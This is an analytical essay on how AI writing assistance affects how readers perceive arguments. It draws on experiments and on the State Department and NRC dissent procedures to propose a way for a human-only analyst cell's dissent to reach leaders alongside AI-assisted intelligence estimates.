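Testing whether readers give more weight to polished writing requires changing the writing while keeping the writer the same. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to doing this. In the main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote another paragraph for each of them, based on a rating of their agreement, a list of their reasons or their finished paragraph. The writers could edit the result. More than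 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them.

On scales from 0 to 100, readers rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative and 9.5 points clearer, and their writers 7.8 points more confident. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from extra content, or the appearance of it.

Readers' impressions shifted by an average of 10.5 points across 20 scales when the model had only a rating to work from. When it had the writer's whole paragraph, the shift was 6.0 points if it was told to improve the paragraph and 4.8 if it was told to rewrite it. These two smaller figures are the closest estimates here of the effect of polish, although a model can still add a new reason when it improves a paragraph.

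Two later studies tested whether these impressions affected readers' trust and opinions. In one, 802 readers could send part of 20 pence to a paragraph's writer, who would receive three times as much and could return some of it. They sent about 1.6 pence more to writers who had used AI. In the other, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposal before and after reading a paragraph about it. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. This advantage was 2.9 points where AI had greatly changed how readers saw the writer, and absent where it had barely changed this.

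These effects are small, and a leader who cares about the outcome might read more carefully than a volunteer. But the study also found that AI raised apparent confidence by 18.3 points for writers whose own paragraphs had seemed among the least confident, and by only 2.6 points for those who had already seemed very confident. Analysts use hedged language to tell readers how far to trust a judgment. If a model has the same effect on intelligence papers, a poorly supported assessment could sound as confident as a well-supported one, and a dissent that admits uncertainty would seem weak beside it.

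Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position may not be enough to prevent exaggeration. Röttger and colleagues did this in another of the studies, and the AI paragraphs still made people's opinions seem 6.2 points more extreme, compared with 7.4 points without the instruction, a difference that could be due to chance. Writers in the main study edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs. Intelligence agencies have reviewers who check for such distortions, so their editing rate should be higher.

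Older research on fluency is a purer test because it changes only how easy the words are to read. Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed people simple claims that a certain town was in a certain country, printed in colours that stood out well or poorly from the background. People judged the easily visible claims true more often than chance, and the others true about as often as chance. The effect was modest, and the participants had little other information, whereas a leader reading a long paper also has its argument to consider.

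Rough writing might help the cell if it made a leader slow down and think, but experiments with hard-to-read fonts don't support this idea overall. Alter and colleagues (2007), in *Overcoming Intuition*, gave 40 Princeton students three trick questions whose obvious answers are wrong. Among those who read the questions in a clear font, 90% got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a hard-to-read font. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, combined this famous experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect on how many problems people solved.

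A cell therefore has no good reason to leave its prose rough. Even if a hard-to-read font had worked, a badly organised paper is hard to read in a different way, because the reader may not find the argument at all.

### What a label costs

Röttger and colleagues' readers did not know that AI was involved. People often think less of a text when they do know. In 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann, described in *LLM or Human?* (2026), disclosing the use of AI lowered trust in people and organisations, apparently because using AI seemed less legitimate. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), the experiments had more than 3,000 participants, and trust fell whether or not people already suspected that AI had helped.

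*LLM or Human?* also describes studies in which people preferred AI-written answers until they learned where the answers came from. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) reports readers' reasons for such changes of mind. The researchers classed 144 responses as doubts about the author's credibility or expertise, and 71 as complaints that the text lacked a human touch or sincerity. One reader thought a persuasive text was well written but felt that it "lacked a soul" after learning of AI's contribution, which was 20%.

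Other studies found weaker effects. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than volunteers do. The label made an article seem less accurate but had little other effect. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people changed their beliefs by similar amounts after advice labelled as human and advice labelled as AI. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, about half the people with a human adviser wrongly thought it was an AI, and they were persuaded about as often as the rest. A label seems to lower people's opinion of a text more reliably than it changes what they do with it.

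Official wording could reduce the penalty further. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) cites a study of news headlines whose researchers thought readers took "AI-generated" to mean that no human had supervised the work. An agency's name on an assessment should rule out that reading. Without an AI label, there might be no penalty at all. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) found no default penalty for posts refined with undisclosed AI help, and warned that added material nobody has checked may make a post more credible to readers.

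Having a human-only cell might itself make readers more sensitive to labels. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which people read Airbnb profiles written by humans. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A leader who receives AI-assisted papers alongside a human-only one is also reading a mixture. The paper also notes that when only some disputed items carry warnings, people find the unmarked ones more credible. An unlabelled dissent might gain a little credibility in the same way, although a warning that something is disputed is much stronger than a note that AI helped to write it.

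These findings do not establish that labelling a text as human-written makes readers think better of it. Suppose readers score a text 6 out of 10 when the label says a human wrote it and 5 when the label says an AI did. Their score for the same text without a label would show whether the AI label lowered the score or the human label raised it, but many studies do not test an unlabelled version. The British study did compare an AI label with no label, so its result shows a penalty for the AI label. West Point cadets did not favour an adviser significantly more for being human, though they did respond to a statement that it was well tested. The evidence that an AI label hurts is therefore stronger than the evidence that a human label helps, and a cell should not count on its name to win readers.

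A label may be more useful for helping readers catch mistakes. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that another radiologist or an AI had already marked. Both used plain boxes, so their marks looked alike. The reviewers corrected 19.1% of the errors in the first reading when they knew who or what had made it, and 13.6% when they did not.

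The reviewers were also about twice as likely to reach the right decision after a wrong AI reading as after a wrong human one. Sossavi and colleagues take this as a sign that the reviewers scrutinised the AI more closely. But the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists did, and many of these, such as harmless calcium deposits, were easy to dismiss. Reviewers may simply have found its errors easier to see. Errors in a fluent assessment are probably harder to spot.

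### When a third person has to choose

A limited search of preprints and medical research found no experiment in which a third person had to choose between a written human dissent and a model-assisted estimate. Most of the experiments above gave each participant one adviser or one text at a time. They can show that a model's paragraph shifts readers' views slightly more than a person's, but a leader with two contradictory papers can use each to look for faults in the other, which might weaken or strengthen the effect of polished writing.

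Such an experiment would be hard to design. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* points out that a researcher can keep the advice identical and change only the name on it, but a human adviser whose advice mimics an AI's is not a typical human adviser. If the person and the model each write freely, their papers will differ in length, content and style at once. A good study would need to vary the polish, the label, the order of the papers and which paper is right, which makes 16 versions even with only two settings for each.

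*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) uses a design that partly fits this question. People judged film reviews with the help of an AI's prediction, and some also saw another person's opinion, which could agree or disagree with the AI's. However, participants could read the reviews and judge for themselves, and the other person's opinion came without supporting reasons.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines a procedure in which a second person settles disagreements between a human and an AI. The study recombined answers from ten existing datasets, in fields such as medical diagnosis and the detection of false news. The procedure was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall than giving people the AI's advice. But the tiebreakers answered the same question on their own, without seeing either of the earlier opinions.

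Still, the study suggests that a correct dissenter could easily lose if one more analyst were asked to settle the dispute. When the first person was wrong and the AI right, the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the first person was right and the AI wrong, the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, because people often get the same cases wrong as an AI does.

The closest match comes from breast screening, where arbitrators see both a human reader's opinion and an AI's. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past mammograms from two British centres. A human reader and a Google AI each gave an opinion, and pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers settled the cases that each centre's rules sent to arbitration. The pairs overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases where it had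 wrongly called back a woman without cancer. They also overruled it in 93 cases where there was a cancer to find, either then or later.

Most of those 93 were cancers that doctors found only later, between screenings or at the next one. Of 371 such cancers in the study, the human reader or the AI had flagged about 124, and the arbitrators upheld only about 31. They had reasons for doubt, since the great majority of cases they reviewed were healthy, and the AI had often marked the wrong spot even when there was a cancer. Like the Israeli officers who had seen many Hamas exercises and no invasion, the arbitrators were usually right to dismiss an alarm, but they also dismissed most of the early warnings.

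Here the machine usually raised the alarm and people rejected it, whereas in a human-only cell people raise the alarm. The arbitrators also judged marks on an image rather than two written arguments, and unlike most leaders, they could examine the evidence themselves.

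## How a human-only dissent could be brought to decision-makers

The breast-screening centres had rules that sent disputed cases to arbitrators. No rule requires that a disputed intelligence assessment go to a president and receive an answer, but two US agencies have partly similar procedures for dissent. The State Department's Dissent Channel carries diplomats' objections to senior officials, who have to reply. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors, gives objectors a review panel, a written decision and an appeal. Neither agency designed its procedure for intelligence estimates, but both procedures are decades old and their faults are fairly well known.

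### The Dissent Channel

In 1970 a group of diplomats signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia. President Nixon phoned a senior State Department official and demanded that he fire them, but they kept their jobs. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2023), the department announced in February 1971 that officers could submit a dissenting statement "without fear of pressure or penalty". The early procedure did not require anyone to act on a dissent, so the Open Forum, a discussion group inside the department, asked for an office that would pass each dissent to senior officials and respond to its recommendations. In April 1972 the department gave this job to the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary of State's in-house advisers. The Foreign Service Journal notes that they still have it.

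The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its rulebook, opened the channel to all employees who are US citizens, at home or abroad. The Congressional Research Service (2017) adds that staff of the US Agency for International Development (USAID) could use it. The department promises "serious, high-level review" and a response, with a target of two working days for an acknowledgement and normally 30 to 60 working days for a substantive reply. Six to twelve weeks may be acceptable for a long-running policy, but the leader in the earlier example had two days. The channel is for "substantive issues of policy", so a cell that only wanted to say an invasion was likely might not qualify.

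The most famous recent dissent cable came from Kabul on July 13, 2021, when 23 members of the embassy staff warned that the Taliban were gaining ground quickly and that the Afghan government could fall soon after American troops left. They urged the department to speed up the evacuation of Afghans who had worked for the United States. The White House announced an evacuation operation the next day, and Kabul fell on August 15. Secretary of State Antony Blinken told Congress that September that he had read and answered the cable, and that it had not predicted a collapse before the withdrawal. By his account, he considered the cable, but it is much harder to tell whether he followed it, because officials must have been planning the evacuation before it arrived.

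The press reported the cable's existence within days of the city's fall, and in 2023 a House committee subpoenaed the text. Blinken resisted, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissenters, and eventually let committee members read a copy without the signers' names. The Foreign Service Journal similarly argues that leaks can turn the channel into a "political weapon" against dissenters or senior officials. But secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the replies are serious.

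Few people use the channel, which has received an average of almost nine messages a year, with a record of 33 in 1977, according to the Foreign Service Journal. The journal says strong dissents may not have changed policy at the time but influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. It belongs to the diplomats' professional association, which admires the channel, so it is a sympathetic source. Even if the claim is correct, influence that takes years to appear would not help a cell warning of an attack next week.

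The channel still existed on paper in 2026. A copy of the State Department's rules from that May exempts the channel's messages from the review required for employees' public statements. In practice its standing is less certain. Ten officers used it in March 2025 to oppose the dismantling of USAID, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), but the administration dismantled the agency anyway. The association later gave the officers an award for constructive dissent, and one winner said that the Secretary of State had publicly denied their cable existed.

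Other evidence about candour in the department is indirect. The American Foreign Service Association's *Trust is Gone* (2026) summarises a survey that 1,061 of its active-duty members answered in August and September. Some said that reports from the field had to reflect Washington's political views and that unwelcome news went unreported. The summary does not give their number, and the association is a union in open conflict with the administration. POGO (2020), a group that monitors the federal government, also cites the Office of Special Counsel's view that it is "untested" whether whistleblower law would protect someone for using a dissent channel.

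### Differing professional opinions

At the NRC, an employee or contractor who disagrees with an established technical, legal or policy position can file a "differing professional opinion", following the steps in the agency's directive (NRC, 2023). A separate "non-concurrence" process covers documents still in draft.

The objector normally has to raise the matter informally first. The filing must then state the agency's existing position, explain how the objector's view differs, and assess what could happen if the agency does not adopt that view. Objectors also rate the issue's urgency, safety significance and complexity, and can suggest people for the review panel. An objector who wants confidentiality can ask a manager to file on their behalf.

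A program manager screens the filing and may try to settle it informally. If that fails, a panel of normally three people reviews it. If the objector supplied a list of candidates, one member comes from that list. The chair cannot be the objector's supervisor and normally comes from another office. The panel and the objector agree on a short summary of the issues so that the panel doesn't spend months on the wrong question. The panel is supposed to ignore the objector's qualifications and motives, which makes sense when the reviewers are engineers who can check the argument themselves. A president usually cannot check it, and so has more reason to care about who is making it.

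The office director or regional administrator decides the case and is not bound by the panel's report. That official must give the objector a written decision with reasons detailed enough for an independent reader to follow. Employees can appeal the decision, normally to the agency's top career manager, but contractors cannot. Objectors must carry out the final decision even if they still disagree.

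Under the 2023 directive, the NRC aimed to decide a case within 135 business days and an appeal within 77. With the 15 days allowed for filing the appeal, the total is 227 business days, or about 45 weeks. NRC records show that in one case, about how to close a long-running reactor safety issue, an employee filed on October 6, 2008, and the agency named a panel on November 4. The panel reported in March 2009, the decision came in May, and the case was under appeal by July.

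In 2026 the agency cut its target time for handling differing opinions to between 11 and 21 business days. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) describes a new tool that ranks each objection by its importance to safety, and says reviewers will work on nothing else until they finish. Congress had asked the agency to keep the effect of these objections on decisions and schedules in proportion to their importance to safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that promotes advanced reactors, had called for faster handling and "off-ramps".

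The agency has tested the new timetable only twice. Those cases took an average of 7.5 business days, but both were non-concurrences, which had historically taken 59 days. For a differing opinion, the 2023 directive allowed 75 business days for the panel's report alone. Full-time reviewers will be quicker than people who fit the work around their ordinary jobs, but a hard technical question may need more than three weeks.

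### Whether the nuclear procedure works

Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, reviewed both processes for the NRC and gathered more than 400 complaints about them. People who had filed objections mostly doubted that the processes were effective, while the managers who decided the cases mostly thought the processes took too much effort. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about slowness but could not confirm or refute the others. The review therefore does not show how often a correct objection changed a decision.

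Many of the people Harrison interviewed agreed that the agency would keep the processes even if they never changed a decision, because it valued giving staff a formal way to express their views and get a response. That is reasonable for an employer, but a human-only cell would need a stricter test because its purpose is to catch errors.

Objectors have reported serious personal consequences. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), 75% of those who answered a survey about their own non-concurrences at the commission said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards. Only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The pool of respondents was small because few people had used the process, and unhappy objectors may have been more likely to respond. The inspector general confirmed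 that several objectors' ratings fell in the period right after they filed, but could not show that the objections caused the drop.

A wider survey of the agency's staff had milder results. A study of reprisals included in the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) reports that in 2015 about 62% of employees would be willing to use one of the two processes and about 15% would not. Of the unwilling, 82% feared negative consequences. They made up about one in eight of all employees, although the agency's written policy forbids reprisals and encourages objections.

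Critics also question the panel's balance. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Decision Making* points out that an objector can nominate only one of the panel's three or more members, so sympathetic members will never be a majority. The other members may still be fair, and giving objectors a majority would make the panel less independent. But a leader should not treat a two-to-one vote against a dissenter as if three randomly chosen experts had voted.

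| | Footnote in an NIE | Dissent Channel | Differing professional opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | To whoever receives the estimate | To the Policy Planning Staff, who pass it to senior officials | To the head or deputy head of the responsible office |
| Reply | None | Yes, normally in 30–60 working days | Yes, with reasons; the target is now 11–21 business days |
| Outside review | None | None required | A panel, normally of three |
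| Appeal | None | None known | Yes, for employees |
| Change of decision | No | No | No |

None of the three guarantees that a decision will change. A cell should not ask for that guarantee, because the cell will sometimes be wrong. A guaranteed reply is more useful, and Israel's control department apparently did not have one in September 2023.

### Debate in front of the leader

The political scientist Alexander George argued in his 1972 article *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* that presidents should hear advisers argue for competing positions before choosing among them. Officials who settle their differences privately may present the president with only one option.

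George set three conditions. The advocates need roughly comparable resources, including rank, information, staff and skill at arguing. The president or a close aide has to supervise the debate, and there must be enough time for a real exchange. George wanted a "custodian", usually the national security adviser, to strengthen weak advocates and bring in missing views. A custodian who also pushed their own policy would have a conflict of interest.

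A human-only cell would struggle to meet the first condition. An AI-assisted team can answer a follow-up question in minutes with ten sourced pages, while six people without AI might need until evening. A custodian could help by giving the cell extra analysts or limiting both teams to the same number of pages.

I. M. Destler replied to George in the same journal with a comment on the proposal's "limits and costs". One problem is time, since a president cannot hold a structured debate on every disputed judgment. Another is that debates favor skilled debaters, even when both sides have equal staff and information. Skill at arguing is a poor guide to the truth, as Jones and colleagues found with their language model. If officials can question an AI system during the meeting, the human-only side could face an opponent that never runs out of replies. It would probably be fairer to have both teams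 write first and then let the leader question the people on each side.

### Showing the president a disagreement

The WMD Commission made more modest proposals in 2005. It thought agencies should show disagreements in the short daily products that influence policymakers most, as well as in long formal estimates. The Director of National Intelligence would have a small staff to ask the right experts to write and to check that the final text showed any sharp differences and the reasons for them. The staff would be too small to do much drafting itself. Only the agencies concerned would need to take part, so the daily briefing would not become a miniature estimate.

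The commission also wanted to replace the President's Daily Brief's "snappy" headlines with plain labels of two or three words, such as "North Korea-Nuclear". Such a label contains no judgment to overstate, but a busy reader learns nothing from it about the article's conclusion and may skip the article.

Some senior policymakers told the commission that they had waited weeks for an answer because analysts did not want to reveal that the agencies disagreed. The commission also did not want officials to have to sort through a pile of conflicting papers themselves, so it proposed one document that explains the dispute. This keeps the information that would be lost if analysts agreed on a single probability, as Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend. However, the staff who write the document could misdescribe the minority's case, so the minority should approve its own part.

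In a 2026 article in the CIA's journal, Pfaff also makes proposals for assessments that AI helped to produce. She would require agencies to separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts analysts used. She would strengthen requirements for dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis. Analysts would use several AI models along with human judgment so that they do not all converge on one answer. Agencies would use audit logs and later reviews to examine cases in which AI-derived judgments led to mistakes.

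Pfaff's own account of AI suggests that marking its contributions will be difficult. She argues that AI affects how analysts frame a problem before they reach any conclusion. Suppose a model lists three explanations for a troop movement and an analyst then writes every word of a paper comparing them. Highlighting the machine-written sentences would mark nothing, although the model had left out a fourth explanation. The record of prompts would be more useful, since a reviewer could see where the list came from. A leader will not read it, but the cell could, after finishing its own estimate.

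Pfaff requires dissent but does not propose a human-only cell. An analyst could meet her requirement by asking a second model to argue the other side, and that dissent might share the first model's blind spots.

### A procedure for the cell

Agencies could combine these ideas into a six-step procedure, though none is known to have done so. The last column of the table marks what is inference.

| Step | Nearest support | What is inference |
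|---|---|---|
| Sealed estimate before seeing the model's | An AI's warning swayed both people and other models in Tao's experiment | That it would sway professional analysts too |
| One format and one human editor | Readers found AI-assisted paragraphs clearer and more informative | That a shared editor would narrow the gap enough to matter |
| The disagreement, and what would settle it, on the first page | The NRC's filing form and agreed summary of issues; the WMD Commission's proposals | That two teams can do this in hours |
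| Published accuracy scores | West Point cadets gave more weight to a well-tested adviser | That leaders respond to a real record, and not only to a sentence about testing |
| Simultaneous delivery | Cadets seldom changed a first answer after hearing advice | That a leader becomes attached to the first paper in the same way |
| Short written reply from the leader's staff | Both agencies' procedures require replies | That having to reply makes the staff weigh the dissent |

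Both teams would answer the same question about a fixed period, such as whether foreign troops will cross the border within 14 days. Otherwise, they might disagree only because they were answering different questions. Each team would write down a probability and its main reasons, and give them to a coordinator who belonged to neither team. The teams would then exchange papers and could revise their estimates, but the original figures would stay on file.

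Sealing takes time. The cell may also miss a report that the other team's software found, but the exchange of papers deals with that problem. Ensuring the cell's independence is harder, because its analysts may talk at lunch with people who have read the model's draft, and AI may have translated or ranked the documents they search. The cell could at least list the software that handled its sources.

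The common editor would be a person, so that the cell's paper remained human-only, and would give both papers the same length limit and order of headings. An editor can remove expressions of doubt or introduce errors while making awkward sentences clearer, so each team should approve its final text, and the editor should not change the probabilities. A common format can also make a hurried paper look as solid as a careful one. A line near the top giving the hours each team spent and the main gaps in its evidence would help readers see the difference.

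The first page would give both estimates, the fact or inference that separates them, and the new information that would move each side. Sometimes no available evidence would settle the dispute. For example, two teams may agree about every tank and still disagree about whether a dictator is bluffing. They should then say so on the page, because a leader who knows this will not postpone the decision to wait for evidence. The teams might also bargain over the wording until the page becomes bland, so if they cannot agree within half an hour, the page could carry two short versions.

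For accuracy, the coordinator could use the Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Analysts get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. An analyst who believes an invasion is 70% likely and reports 70% can expect an average score of 0.21 (0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49). Reporting 90% to get the leader's attention worsens the expected score to 0.25.

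A small cell's record will be unreliable for years, though. A cell that is right in 60% of its disputes over the long run still has about a one in three chance of being right in no more than half of its first 12. The coordinator should therefore score both teams on every question they answer, including those they agree on, and show how many questions the average covers. Teams might then avoid hard questions, so the coordinator should choose the questions. A useful warning can also be scored as wrong if the leader mobilises and the neighbour then backs down. "Published" here would have to mean available to leaders and their staff, since most of the forecasts would be secret.

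Delivering both papers together means holding back the one finished first, and an agency would deserve criticism for delaying a warning by hours over minor edits. The coordinator could avoid this by sending both sealed probabilities immediately if either is high enough to justify urgent action, and sending the full papers together later. Simultaneous delivery is impossible if the leader can ask an AI system for an assessment directly. In that case, the best available remedy may be for the system to show that a human-only estimate exists, or when one is due.

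The leader's staff would then answer the dissent in a few sentences, saying either which claim they found unconvincing and what evidence would change their minds, or what the leader had done because of the dissent. This reply could become a formality, since an aide can write "we have carefully considered your views" without opening the paper. Most of the objectors who answered the nuclear agency's survey did not feel that the agency had fully considered their views, despite its formal process. Requiring the reply to mention a specific claim makes it harder to pretend to have read the paper, though an aide could ask a language model to write a suitable sentence. A short phone call between the aide and the cell's head would be a better check.

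No subordinate can force a president to do any of this. A president would have to order the staff to reply and could cancel the order at any time. The procedure is therefore most likely to exist under leaders who already want to hear dissent, and would help them mainly on busy days, when they might otherwise miss a dissent.

### Which dissents deserve an answer

A staff that had to answer every dissent would soon answer all of them badly. The nuclear agency ranks objections by their importance for safety. A cell's coordinator could ask whether the disagreement would change what the leader should do, using a simple rule:

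threshold = cost of acting ÷ loss that acting would prevent

If mobilising the army would cost 8 units and would prevent a loss of 20 in an invasion, it is worth doing when the chance of an invasion is above 40%. An assessment of 15% and a dissent of 30% are both below that threshold, so the leader would not mobilise on either estimate, and a line about the dissent in the daily briefing may be enough. If the dissent is 55%, the leader has to decide which team to believe, so the dissent needs a full reply. Nobody can measure the cost and the loss precisely, and an official who wanted to bury a dissent could choose figures that make it seem irrelevant to the decision. The leader's staff should therefore set the figures before seeing either team's estimate.

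### The two-day crisis, hour by hour

The timetable below shows how the procedure might work in the invented crisis from the start, in which a leader had two days to tell an exercise from an invasion. Full mobilisation has the 40% threshold just described. Smaller precautions, such as calling commanders back from leave, would cause a loss of 0.5 units and prevent a loss of 5, so they are worthwhile if the probability of invasion is above 10%.

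| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Satellite images show armoured units moving toward the border. The coordinator gives both teams the same question: will ground forces cross within 14 days? |
| 1 | The AI-assisted team already has a readable draft. A duty officer tells the leader's staff what the images show, without a judgment. |
| 5 | The teams hand in sealed estimates: 15% from the AI-assisted team and 55% from the cell. One is above 40%, so the coordinator sends both figures to the leader's staff, marked as unreviewed. |
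| 6 | The teams exchange papers and find that they read one report differently. An informant saw blood supplies arriving at field hospitals. The AI-assisted draft lists this as normal for an exercise, but an analyst in the cell knows that the last three exercises used no blood. |
| 8 | The AI-assisted team moves to 25% and the cell to 50%. The coordinator asks officers to question the informant again. |
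| 10 | The editor returns both papers, and each team corrects its own. |
| 12 | The leader receives both papers with the shared first page, questions both teams in one meeting, and orders the smaller precautions. |
| 30 | The informant admits to having seen refrigerated lorries but not what was inside. The estimates fall to 20% and 35%. |
| 34 | The staff reply that the blood report was the cell's best evidence and is now too weak to justify mobilising. They will reconsider if the units stay after the exercise's announced end. |
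| 48 | The leader keeps the precautions and decides against full mobilisation. |

Suppose the neighbour's troops go home ten days later. On the sealed estimates, the AI-assisted team gets a Brier score of about 0.02 and the cell about 0.30, so the cell's record suffers. The leader heeded the cell's dissent without following it, and the dissent still did some good because it made officials check a report that the AI-assisted team had passed over.

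Even here, the procedure delayed the full AI-assisted assessment, which could have reached the leader around hour 6 but arrived at hour 12. If an invasion had begun at hour 9, the leader would have had two unexplained numbers that were 40 percentage points apart. The timetable also depended on luck, since the informant was reachable and the two teams disagreed about something that one conversation could check.

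Suppose somebody leaks the first page on the third day, while the troops are still at the border. A reporter would want the page because it is short, clear and secret, and the headline would be that the leader rejected a warning of invasion. Limiting the number of copies would make a leak less likely but not impossible. The written reply would help the leader, because it gives a reason and was written before anyone knew how the crisis would end. But it would also reveal to the neighbour what the informant had seen. After that, a leader might tell the staff to give future replies only by phone, and investigators would later have trouble finding out whether anyone had weighed the dissent.
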